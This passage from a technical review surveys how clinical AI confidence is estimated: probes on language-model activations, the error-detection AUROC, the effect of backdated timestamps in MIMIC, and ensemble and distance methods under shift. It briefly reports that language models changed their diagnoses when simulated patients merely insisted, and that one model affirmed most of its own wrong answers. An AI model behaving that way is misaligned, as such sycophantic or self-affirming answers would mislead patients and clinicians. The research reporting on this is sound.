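Half of the alerts are wrong whichever reason the explanation gives, so the explanation alone has an error-detection AUROC of 0.5. The nurse's knowledge alone also has an AUROC of 0.5, because half of the alerts are wrong in each group of patients. A nurse who uses both can detect errors better, because 80% of alerts are wrong when the stated reason has an innocent cause in that patient, compared with 20% otherwise. Doubting the alerts with an innocent cause and trusting the rest gives an AUROC of 0.80.

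Computational tests can't rule this out, since no clinician takes part in them. To demonstrate it, an experiment would have to show that an explanation predicts errors poorly by itself and that clinicians nevertheless catch more errors with it than with the prediction alone. None of the experiments above shows both. Jabbour's participants had the necessary knowledge, since any of them could have said that bone density does not cause pneumonia, but the heatmaps still did not clearly protect them from the model's errors.

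One child in the genetics study had Kabuki syndrome, but the network classified the child's photograph as 22q11.2 deletion syndrome with 89.5% probability. The heatmap highlighted the eyebrows, which have a characteristic shape in Kabuki syndrome, so a geneticist who knew this could have used it as a clue to the right diagnosis. But an expert who reviewed the case for Sümer and colleagues thought that many clinicians would not know this and that the highlighting might have distracted them. The geneticists who saw the heatmap were less confident in the wrong answer, but their accuracy on this child fell more than that of the group without it.

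The best evidence that explanations of wrong predictions can help comes from people with no medical knowledge. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, asked 4,302 online participants whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Participants whose first impression was wrong were more likely to correct it when the AI's prediction came with an explanation, even if the prediction was also wrong. Genc and colleagues expected this because weak reasons for a conclusion people already hold can make them reconsider it. Participants could check the reasons against the report's text, which is easier than checking a heatmap against a patient.

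## Probing experiments that read confidence from internal activations

Showing clinicians a confidence score can help only if the score tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A language model's activations might yield a better score than its outputs, because the model computes thousands of numbers for every word and then reduces them to a choice of the next word. To test this, researchers train probes (small classifiers) on the activations. Most of their experiments use questions with known answers, such as trivia and medical exams.

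### How to build a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of activations for each token. Qwen 2.5 7B, the small language model from the kidney-injury study, has 28 layers, each with 3,584 activations per token.

To train a probe, researchers run the model on a set of questions without changing its weights. For each question, they save the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token before the answer or the first one after it. They mark each answer as right (1) or wrong (0) and fit a logistic regression that predicts the mark from the activations. In the notation of *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026),

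$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list with one weight for each of them, $b$ is a constant and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Suppose a tiny model has only two activations, 2 and −1, and training has given them the weights 0.8 and 0.5, with a constant of −0.3. The sum is 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.8, which σ turns into a probability of 69%.

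A probe on one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,584 weights. With only 800 training answers, some set of weights will almost always fit the marks perfectly, even if the marks are random. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and test the probe on new questions. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) includes a check in which some probes were trained on shuffled marks. On new questions, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.488, about chance, while probes trained on the true marks reached 0.775.

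Researchers need a separate set of labeled questions to choose which layer to probe. A researcher who tries 28 layers on the test questions and reports the best one will overstate how well the probe works, because the best score is partly due to chance. Mishra and colleagues chose their layers on the test questions, but about eight layers typically did nearly as well as the best, so the overstatement is probably small.

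More complicated probes have brought little improvement. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small neural networks did no better than logistic regression. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler probe. They averaged the activations for right and wrong answers separately, then checked which average a new answer's activations were closer to. This method came within 0.02 of a trained probe's AUROC. For GPT-2, a small early language model, 25 labeled examples were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.69.

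Researchers who want to read the probe's output as a probability usually recalibrate it. This takes additional labeled answers, which should not overlap with those used for training or testing.

### Other scores from the same model

For a language model, output confidence is usually the average probability of the tokens in its answer. Researchers can also show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and look at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the *yes-probability*, known in the literature as P(True), is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

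The yes-probability is closer to a probe than it looks. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the activations at its final layer by that token's weights and adding up the results. If $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ are the weights for the two tokens and $h$ is the list of final activations, then

$$p_{\text{yes}}=\frac{e^{u_{\text{yes}}\cdot h}}{e^{u_{\text{yes}}\cdot h}+e^{u_{\text{no}}\cdot h}}=\sigma\bigl((u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}})\cdot h\bigr)$$

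This is the formula for a probe with weights $u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}}$ and no constant. A trained probe can use an earlier layer, and its weights come from labeled answers to a particular kind of question. This training can improve the probe's performance on similar questions but worsen it on different ones.

Stated confidence has done poorly in medical tests. In the kidney-injury study, it was about 0.94 for nearly every patient. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared ways of prompting models to state their confidence on questions about medical images and found that none consistently improved calibration. Asking a model the same question several times and counting how often its answers agreed gave better calibration, but it takes more computation.

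### Where probes improve calibration

The largest reported improvement comes from PING, a tool that trains a probe for prediction and calibration together. Berkowitz, Kivelson and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs*, tested it on several benchmarks, including MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It reduced ECE by up to 96%, enough to bring an ECE of 0.25 down to 0.01. However, a low ECE doesn't mean that the probe can pick out wrong answers, since a probe that gives every answer the same score can have an ECE of zero.

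How a probe combines the activations of many tokens can also affect its calibration. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a language model that forecasts news events and writes out its reasoning first. They compared three ways of combining the activations across the text:

- Mean pooling averages each activation over all the tokens.
- Attention pooling also takes an average but learns which tokens to weight more heavily.
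- Covariance pooling multiplies activations together before averaging, which captures whether they tend to be high at the same tokens.

For example, suppose that two activations in one text are (2, 0) at the first token and (0, 2) at the second, while in another text they are (1, 1) at both tokens. Mean pooling gives (1, 1) for both texts. But the product of the two activations averages 0 in the first text and 1 in the second, so covariance pooling gives different results for them.

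The attention and covariance probes ranked forecasts about equally well, but the attention probes were overconfident, so Sarfati and colleagues chose a covariance probe. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated a probability of about 93%, its forecast was right only 70% of the time. The probe was also better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from two other news sources, but its ECE rose to 0.064 on one and 0.140 on the other.

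The probe ranked the original forecasts no better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. Probes ranked better than stated confidence for two general-purpose models without the forecasting training, at 0.768 against 0.669 and 0.783 against 0.691. In some responses, the reasoning had already revealed the answer or the probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed these responses, the probe's advantage fell from 0.099 to 0.055 for the first model, with a confidence interval that just included zero, and rose from 0.092 to 0.110 for the second.

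The calibration comparison favors the probes because each one learned from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, while the stated confidence was not recalibrated. Using the same outcomes to recalibrate the stated confidence, for instance by relabeling 93% as 70%, would have left its ranking of the forecasts unchanged and probably removed much of the difference in ECE.

Sarfati and colleagues did recalibrate the alternatives to the probe in a separate test on competition math problems. For a model with extra training in stating its confidence, recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143. But for the same model without that training, the probe's ECE was much lower, at 0.083 against 0.270 for the best alternative.

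*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found that a probe was far better calibrated than stated confidence on four sets of factual questions. On math problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer reliable. A hospital that applies a probe to a new kind of question would probably need to recalibrate it.

### Medical exam questions in four writing styles

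Mishra and colleagues tested probes on medical questions in more detail. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote every pair in four styles, producing 4,000 versions: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, the shorthand of clinical notes, and internet slang.

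Mishra and colleagues gave each version to four open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, along with a question asking whether the answer was medically correct. The probe used the activations at the end of the question, before the model replied. They trained the probe on textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100. They also tested it on new styles and question sets, and trained separate probes with some medical specialties left out.

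| Change from the training questions | Mean change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Different writing style | −0.095 |
| Different medical specialties | −0.031 |
| Different question set: MMLU-medical | −0.12 |
| Different question set: MedMCQA | −0.21 |

The probe's AUROC fell from 0.775 in each test, but the probe was still moderately useful after a change of style or specialty. It was nearly useless on MedMCQA, where the AUROC for the four models was between 0.52 and 0.60. A probe trained on MedMCQA did almost as badly on MedQA, with an AUROC of 0.607.

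Clinical shorthand, which hospitals often use, was the hardest style for all four models. Training on a mixture of styles recovered an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles, and about twice that on clinical notes for two of the models. The size of the style effect also depends on the rule for choosing the layer. Under other rules, the average drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.160, so a change of style could reduce performance more than the move to MMLU-medical.

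To find out why the AUROC was so low on MedMCQA, Mishra and colleagues had Claude rewrite 100 of its questions as patient stories like those in MedQA, with the same answers. The AUROC hardly changed, at 0.559 against 0.561 for the originals, so the format didn't explain the low score. The effects of style and specialty together were also too small to explain the drop. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong options were written. The difficulty of the questions may matter too, since activations can't help much if the model has learned little about the subject.

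The probes also often rejected correct answers that contained an explicit "not" or "no". This matters in medicine because records contain many statements such as "no chest pain". On 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, the AUROC was 0.695 and 0.680 for the two larger models but 0.606 and 0.542 for the smaller ones.

The raw scores were badly calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.341. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135. Much of the remaining error may be noise, because each ECE was calculated from only about 100 test answers. With ten bins, each bin holds about ten answers, so even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance.

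A fixed alarm threshold would also be a problem, because the best threshold for one of the models ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. A hospital that tuned the threshold on textbook questions could flag almost every answer in another style, or almost none.

The yes-probability did about as well as the probe on the two larger models, coming within 0.01 on Qwen 2.5 7B and tying on Llama 3 8B. It was 0.05 and 0.04 worse on the two smaller models. On the larger models, its performance also dropped less than the probe's when the style changed. Since the yes-probability needs no labeled answers for training, a hospital would have little reason to build a probe for those models.

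The probe beat token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each token it writes, by 0.13 to 0.31. But entropy was a weak baseline in this test, because a model that confidently replies "No" to a wrong answer has the same low entropy as one that confidently replies "Yes" to a right answer.

### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

Mishra and colleagues supplied the answers that the models judged. It is harder to pick out the wrong answers among those a model has chosen itself, which is what error detection requires.

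Suppose a model gets 78 of 100 two-option questions right, and a probe gives 1 to the option the model would pick and 0 to the other. If researchers test the probe on both options for every question, 78% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones score 1, so the AUROC is 0.78, the same as the model's accuracy. But if they test it only on the answers the model gives, all 100 score 1, including the 22 wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the probe can't detect any of the model's errors.

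Real probes give graded scores and probably do better than this. Still, an AUROC of 0.775 on supplied answers doesn't measure how well a probe would detect the model's own mistakes.

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on models' own answers to 500 trivia questions. It compared each model's best probe across several layers and tokens with the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

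| Model | Parameters | Share of answers right | Probe AUROC | Output confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 10% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 44% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
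| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 billion | 64% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Output confidence outperformed the probes for all five models with at least 410 million parameters. (The paper's text gives the number as six, but its results show five.) The gaps were largest for the two biggest models, which are most like those people would use today. Roy and colleagues trained and tested the probes on only 500 labeled answers per model, and more might have helped. The probes have the practical advantage of working before the model writes anything, but at that point the AUROC for Qwen 2.5 7B was only 0.630.

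Larger models can have informative outputs too. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B more than 7,000 trivia questions. Its stated confidence and token probabilities detected errors with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76, respectively. When the researchers showed the model its own wrong answers and asked whether they were correct, it said yes to 68%.

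A probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the model's own judgment of whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.986. That judgment is often wrong, so even a probe that predicted it perfectly would miss two-thirds of the wrong answers.

A model's written reasoning also contains clues to its errors, so a classifier that uses only the text is an alternative to a probe. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 144,000 attempts at math problems and compared it with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or changed course. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models they studied, and the text classifier's was 0.78 and 0.77. Adding the probe's score to the text classifier's features raised its AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041.

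The activations contain a little information that the text features miss. The improvement was small, but its confidence intervals excluded zero. Sarfati and colleagues found a larger advantage on math problems, but they measured it against token probabilities and stated confidence, so part of it may reflect clues that were visible in the text.

Subhnil and colleagues' probe was also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.014 and 0.024 for the two models, but it missed most of the wrong answers. An error counted as caught only if the probe gave the answer less than a 50% chance of being right. When most answers are right, a calibrated probe may rate few of them that low, so it can easily miss most of the errors.

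The probe missed some kinds of error more than others. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the models from various points in their reasoning to determine whether a wrong answer was bad luck or a more persistent failure. For the larger model, the probe missed 47% of wrong answers when another attempt could have succeeded, 80% when the model almost never solved the problem, and 81% when one step had put the right answer out of reach.

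*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports a similar weakness on factual questions, where the probe failed to detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently. A clinical model that has learned an outdated drug dose would make this kind of error. Asking it again would not reveal the error either, because it would give the same dose each time.

Cho and colleagues found more hopeful results on questions about popular misconceptions, where models can be confidently wrong. Probes did much better than the yes-probability on these questions, and the two did equally well on ordinary factual ones. But Cho and colleagues, like Mishra and colleagues, supplied the right and wrong answers, so the misconceptions result doesn't contradict the failure on models' own consistent errors.

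Probes trained on one of Cho and colleagues' question sets did little better than chance on the others, with AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several sets together raised AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for most of the larger models. A hospital would likely benefit from training a probe on many kinds of questions, although it would need labeled answers for each kind.

### Detecting hazards and detecting errors

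Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a large gap between what could be read from a model's activations and what it answered. They gave 400 patient messages and descriptions of patients to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked whether each contained a danger that needed action. Physicians had judged that 144 did, with dangers including drug interactions, allergic reactions and emergencies in pregnancy. The model identified 65 of these cases, or 45%. A probe trained on the model's activations to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones had an AUROC of 0.982.

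Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. The subtraction is misleading because an AUROC and a share of hazards caught are different quantities. The difference in accuracy is still large, with the probe right on about 96% of the cases and the model's answers right on 70%.

Much of the gap, however, came from the software that read the model's answers. It looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved version raised the share of hazards caught to 73%.

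The probe's task may also have been easier than it appears. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A detector that only recognized whether a physician or a patient wrote the text would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that word choice revealed a lot about whether a case was dangerous. Only 12 of the real messages were dangerous, too few to show how well the probe would do on real messages alone.

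Even a perfect hazard probe would not measure confidence. For example, a model might tell one patient with a severe allergic reaction to call an ambulance and reassure another patient with the same reaction. A hazard probe should give both patients' messages a high score because both patients are in danger. An error detector should give the two answers different scores because only the reassurance is wrong. For a harmless message, the hazard score should be low whether the model reassures the patient or raises a false alarm, even though only the false alarm is an error.

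One could detect errors by flagging every case where the probe disagrees with the model's answer. This would probably work well on these 400 cases, since the probe was right much more often than the model. But a clinic with such a good probe could use it to triage patients and ignore the model's answers. The second model in the kidney-injury study could also have been used on its own.

In one measurement closer to error detection, Basu and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that separated the 65 hazards the model had caught from the 79 it had missed, and found one with an AUROC of 0.814. They describe no held-out cases for this measurement, and with thousands of activations and only 144 cases, a direction can separate the two groups well by chance. About half of the 79 misses also no longer counted as misses under the improved reading of the answers, so the direction may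 partly separate different ways of phrasing the same advice. A clinic would also need to know already that a case was dangerous before it could use the direction.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) more cleanly separated detecting a mistake from predicting a wrong final answer. The researchers gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a mistake in an earlier step. Probes detected the planted mistake with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probes did little better than chance at predicting whether it would lead to a wrong final answer. The probes' scores were high whether or not the model recovered from the mistake.

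Finding a signal in the activations also doesn't mean that changing it will fix the answer. Roy and colleagues shifted the activations of each of their seven models in the direction that the probe associated with correct answers. They tried six strengths per model and corrected no errors. Basu and colleagues' best attempt corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of the 65 correct detections.

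### From exam questions to patient care

Wrong answers are harder to find in practice than tests with equal numbers of right and wrong answers suggest. Mishra and colleagues used such tests, but a good model makes far fewer errors. OpenAI's o3, for example, answers 93% of MedQA questions correctly. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.775 and its scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. A threshold that catches half of the wrong answers would also flag about 14% of the right ones. If half of all answers were wrong, 78% of the flagged answers would be errors, but at o3's error rate of 7% the share would fall to 21%, and staff would face about four false alarms for every error caught.

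A model that does well on exam questions may do poorly on harder cases. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) note in *The Patient Is Always Right?* that o3's accuracy falls from 93% on MedQA to 51% on DiagnosisArena, which is built from longer and less uniform case reports. The mix of errors probably differs too, and the tests on MedMCQA suggest that a probe's ranking may not hold under that change.

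An exam question also supplies all the relevant facts at once. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) points out that existing medical evaluations of confidence don't account for how confidence should change as more information arrives. A doctor may see a patient with chest pain and learn an hour later that a blood test was abnormal. A useful confidence score would have to be reliable at both points, but an exam tests it only at the second.

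In real conversations, a model's diagnosis can change even when the patient provides no new facts. Manoranjan and colleagues had a simulated patient insist on a diagnosis, or object to the model's, without mentioning any new symptoms. Nine language models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations. A probe that had rated the first diagnosis as likely correct would have to be run again on the new one, and the patient's insistence might also have affected the activations it uses. None of the probing experiments tested this.

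Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, used 100 hospital discharge summaries written by doctors and 100 written by a language model. Medical experts had marked every statement in them that the patient's notes did not support. The researchers ran each summary through a model twice, once with the notes and once without, and took hundreds of measurements at each word. A classifier trained on the experts' marks separated unsupported words from supported ones with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on the model and the type of summary.

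This is a good result on real clinical text, but only some of the measurements came from activations. One of the most useful measurements was how much the notes changed the model's output scores. Linear probes on activations alone had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.72, but the comparison was unfair because these probes were trained to predict the model's uncertainty, not the experts' marks. In the summaries written by a language model, only about 2% of the words were unsupported, and the average precision (the share of flagged words that are really unsupported, averaged over possible thresholds) was at most 0.29.

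Most of the probing experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may behave differently. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the two larger models had better probes than the smaller ones, but also better yes-probabilities. It is still unclear whether probes regain an advantage in models many times that size.

A hospital could not run a probing experiment on many of the strongest models, because a probe needs access to activations, which vendors of commercial models generally don't provide. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,000 medical questions and asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

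A vendor could train its model to state the probe's score, so that users would not need access to the activations. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tried this with open models and found that their stated confidence became much better calibrated, but the trained models still failed to detect their consistent errors. Many of the risk models that hospitals routinely use are logistic regressions or collections of decision trees, which have no hidden layers to probe, so confidence estimates for them have to come from their outputs.

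## Retrospective studies of confidence when patient records change

Patient records differ between hospitals and change over the years. To study how this affects a model's confidence, researchers train the model on one set of patients, freeze it, and run it on stored records from a later year, a different hospital, or an age group missing from the training data. They give the model only the entries made before the moment of prediction. Since the outcomes are already in the archive, they can check immediately whether confidence was lower for the wrong predictions.

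### Where the records come from

Most of these studies use two public collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC and eICU. All MIMIC records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 46,520 patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and MIMIC-IV adds later years and patients outside intensive care. eICU covers more than 200,000 admissions to intensive care units across the US in 2014 and 2015. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) notes that few other public datasets include several institutions, so much of the evidence about moving models between hospitals depends on eICU. It also cites a study in which several leading methods for handling changes in the data did not improve predictions of death across eICU's hospitals.

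These studies usually test models that predict death in hospital, partly because the archive records that outcome for every patient. Laboratory values are harder to use because many patients never have the test. A troponin result, which can reveal heart damage, exists only for patients whose doctor ordered it, and a model may do worse on the others. *Beyond the Training Distribution* adjusts for these missing results and for differences between patients when it estimates a model's error at three other eICU hospitals. For BNP, a blood marker of heart failure, the estimated error at two of them was significantly larger than expected from the home hospital's results. The estimates for troponin were more stable.

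A model can also become outdated at the hospital where it was trained. *BEDS-Bench* (Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 study by Nestor and colleagues in which models trained on MIMIC-III did significantly worse on patients more recent than those in their training data.

### Diagnoses from the future

A replay can mislead if its timestamps are wrong. Many databases list the diagnoses from a hospital stay without recording when doctors made them. If conversion software dates them all to admission, a model predicting at hour six will receive diagnoses that doctors made days later.

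*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) measured the effect in 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients who had stayed in hospital for at least 72 hours. About 3.2% had died by the day after discharge. The researchers trained one logistic regression on backdated histories and another on histories limited to what was available at the time, then tested both on new patients. The table gives the results for predictions made six hours after admission.

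| Training histories | Test histories | AUROC for predicting death | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated | Backdated | 0.965 | 0.654 |
| Backdated | As known at six hours | 0.642 | 0.071 |
| As known at six hours | As known at six hours | 0.829 | 0.222 |

A careless study would report 0.965 for a model that would score 0.642 when used in a hospital. The model trained on patient histories as they stood at the time of prediction would have performed much better there.

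Suppose a patient's heart stops on day three. In the backdated training data, the patient's record contains the diagnosis "cardiac arrest" from the start, so a record without it means that no arrest occurred during the stay. At hour six in a real hospital, a record without it means only that no arrest has happened yet. This difference is a concept shift, even though the hospital and its patients are the same.

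Smaller timing errors had less effect. For one patient in MIMIC-IV, staff drew blood for a thyroid test at hour 40 and the result arrived at hour 48. A model trained as if all such results were available when blood was drawn had an AUROC within 0.012 of that of a model that used results only after they arrived.

Yang and colleagues measured how well the models ranked patients by risk and did not study confidence. For a rare outcome, however, ranking patients by risk is nearly equivalent to using confidence to detect errors. If no patient's predicted risk reaches a 50% cut-off, the model predicts survival for everyone, and its errors are exactly the patients who die. Confidence in survival is one minus the risk of death, so the error-detection AUROC equals the ordinary AUROC. Backdated records would therefore inflate both. The two AUROCs are no longer equal if the hospital lowers the cut-off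 so that the model raises alerts, because false alerts also count as errors.

### Measuring disagreement

Confidence can also come from comparing several models. An ensemble is a set of $K$ networks that differ in their random seeds or in the patients they trained on. Each network gives a patient its own risk $p_k$, and the average $\bar p$ serves as the prediction. The standard deviation of the $K$ risks measures how much the networks disagree. Another measure is mutual information:

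$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy $H$ is 1 at a risk of 50% and falls to 0 as the risk approaches 0% or 100%. If 200 networks all return 50%, both terms are 1 and the mutual information is 0. If half of them return 10% and half return 90%, the average is still 50%, but $H(p_k)$ is 0.47 for each network, so the mutual information is 0.53.

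Training a network many times takes a lot of computation, but dropout sampling gets several predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off some of the network's units at random during each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Software normally turns dropout off after training. If it stays on, running the same record 50 times gives 50 slightly different risk estimates, which researchers treat like the predictions of an ensemble. A Bayesian neural network gets a similar effect by storing a range of plausible values for each weight and drawing new values for every run.

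Dusenberry and colleagues compared their ensemble of 200 networks, which had about 1.2 billion parameters in total, with Bayesian alternatives. One alternative, a network with Bayesian weights only in the layer that encodes the record entries, had 7.2 million parameters and gave a similar spread of predicted risks for individual patients.

The results suggest that disagreement partly duplicates the information in the risk score. It rose with age, as the death rate did, and was higher for patients who died. But it isn't a simple function of risk, because patients with the same average risk can have different spreads. The random seed also affected which patients got better predictions. Networks that predicted death better in men tended to predict it worse in women, with a correlation of −0.44. All of these patients came from the same database as the training data, so the study doesn't show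 how disagreement changes after a shift.

### Measuring distance from the training patients

Networks may agree about a patient who is unlike any they trained on, so other methods measure unfamiliarity directly. One compares the activations $h$ that a network computes for the patient with the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the training patients' activations:

$$d^2=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

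This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in activations that vary little. Suppose a network has two uncorrelated activations with standard deviations of 1 and 4, and a new patient's activations are each 4 above their mean. The steadier activation contributes 4² = 16 to $d^2$ and the more variable one contributes 1² = 1, so $d$ is about 4.1.

Another approach does not use the prediction model. An autoencoder compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. It learns to do this well for the training patients, so a poor reconstruction suggests that a patient is unlike them.

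Deep kernel learning makes distance part of the prediction. It passes a network's activations to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a patient's outcome from those of similar training patients. A common measure of the similarity between patients $x$ and $x'$ is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If there is only one training patient and no noise in the data, that patient removes a share $k^2$ of the uncertainty (the variance) about a new one. This share is 37% at a distance of $\ell$ and about 0.01% at $3\ell$. A patient far from all the training data therefore gets an uncertain prediction, whereas an ordinary network might extrapolate and return a risk near 0% or 100%.

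A confidence estimate based on the distance between patients' activations fails if the network gives an unfamiliar patient the same activations as a familiar one, because the distance between them is then zero. SNGP, one of seven algorithms that Avati and colleagues tested, is designed to prevent this. It ends in a Gaussian process and constrains the earlier layers so that patients with different records also have different activations.

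The measured distance also depends on how the software encodes the records. *SMI* (2026) fitted a statistical model to encoded patient records from one eICU hospital and checked how well it described those from another. For the same patients, the hospitals differed less under an encoding based on medical hierarchies than under one from BioBERT, a biomedical language model.

A distance measure can be used on the first day at a new hospital because, unlike a correctness probe, it needs no labeled errors. But it can't learn, as a probe can, that some ordinary-looking patients are hard to predict, so it will flag an unusual patient with an obvious prognosis but not a typical patient whose chances are even.

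### Unfamiliar patients

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested ensembles, dropout sampling, Bayesian networks and simpler confidence scores on intensive-care records. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of measurements such as blood pressure and temperature. The researchers tested whether uncertainty was higher for patients unlike the training data, again using an AUROC. They did not test whether it was higher for wrong predictions.

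One test multiplied a randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a data error might. A useful method should become more uncertain as the values become more implausible, but most methods became more confident, with AUROCs far below 0.5.

The mistyped temperature in the earlier example could mislead a sepsis model and its copies in the same way. This problem did not affect the autoencoder or another method that measures unfamiliarity directly.

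Those two methods did little better than the rest when the unfamiliar patients were real. Ulmer and colleagues left groups such as Black patients, patients with epilepsy and emergency admissions out of the training data, then tested the methods on them. No method recognized any group as unfamiliar except newborns, who differed most from the other patients.

Emergency admissions are the most worrying case. The models ranked these patients' risk of death with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general, and the models' uncertainty scores barely distinguished the group from familiar patients. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that such models would confidently give poor predictions until staff had treated enough patients to notice. If the models predicted survival for nearly everyone, confidence would still have separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an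 AUROC of roughly 0.7, but staff could not have told from the scores that predictions for this group were less reliable.

The researchers also trained models on MIMIC-III and tested them on eICU patients, and vice versa. Some ensembles and Bayesian methods partly identified eICU patients as unfamiliar, but none reliably identified patients from the other database in both directions. This failure matters less because the models predicted death about as well in the other database, so a warning about every patient there would mostly have been a false alarm.

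### When confidence ought to fall

Avati and colleagues made this objection a year later, arguing that confidence should fall only when predictions get worse. In their tests, models trained on men predicted deaths equally well in women, so they argue that confidence was correctly the same for both.

The BEDS-Bench benchmark combines MIMIC-III with records from a children's intensive care unit in Zhejiang, China. To make the two datasets comparable, its developers translated diagnosis and drug codes into shared vocabularies and dropped entries with no counterpart. They then trained seven algorithms on one group of patients and tested them on others.

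The table gives results for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a Bayesian network like one of those Dusenberry and colleagues studied. Both were trained on patients aged 15 to 50 in Boston. The ECE compares predicted risks with observed death rates. The "unfamiliarity" columns give the chance that an older patient gets a less confident prediction than a patient under 50.

| Age of test patients | Forest, AUROC for death | Forest, ECE | Forest, unfamiliarity | Bayesian, AUROC for death | Bayesian, ECE | Bayesian, unfamiliarity |
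|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–50 | 0.784 | 0.119 | – | 0.775 | 0.129 | – |
| 50–60 | 0.790 | 0.185 | 0.782 | 0.793 | 0.137 | 0.490 |
| 60–70 | 0.712 | 0.201 | 0.774 | 0.744 | 0.156 | 0.488 |
| 70–80 | 0.706 | 0.220 | 0.780 | 0.696 | 0.176 | 0.496 |
| Over 80 | 0.623 | 0.264 | 0.778 | 0.667 | 0.225 | 0.488 |

Calibration got steadily worse with age for both algorithms. The forest predicted deaths as well as ever for patients in their fifties and much worse for those over 80, but its confidence fell by about the same amount in both groups. The Bayesian network's confidence did not fall at all. A nurse could not have used either model's confidence to tell which age groups that model handled badly.

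The forest's lower confidence may also reflect older patients' higher risk of death rather than unfamiliarity with such patients. Avati and colleagues treat predictions near 50% as uncertain, as many studies do. If 10% of patients die, a 50% risk is five times the average, which a doctor would read as a strong warning. Older patients are more likely to die, so an accurate model would predict risks closer to 50% for them even if it had trained on thousands of them.

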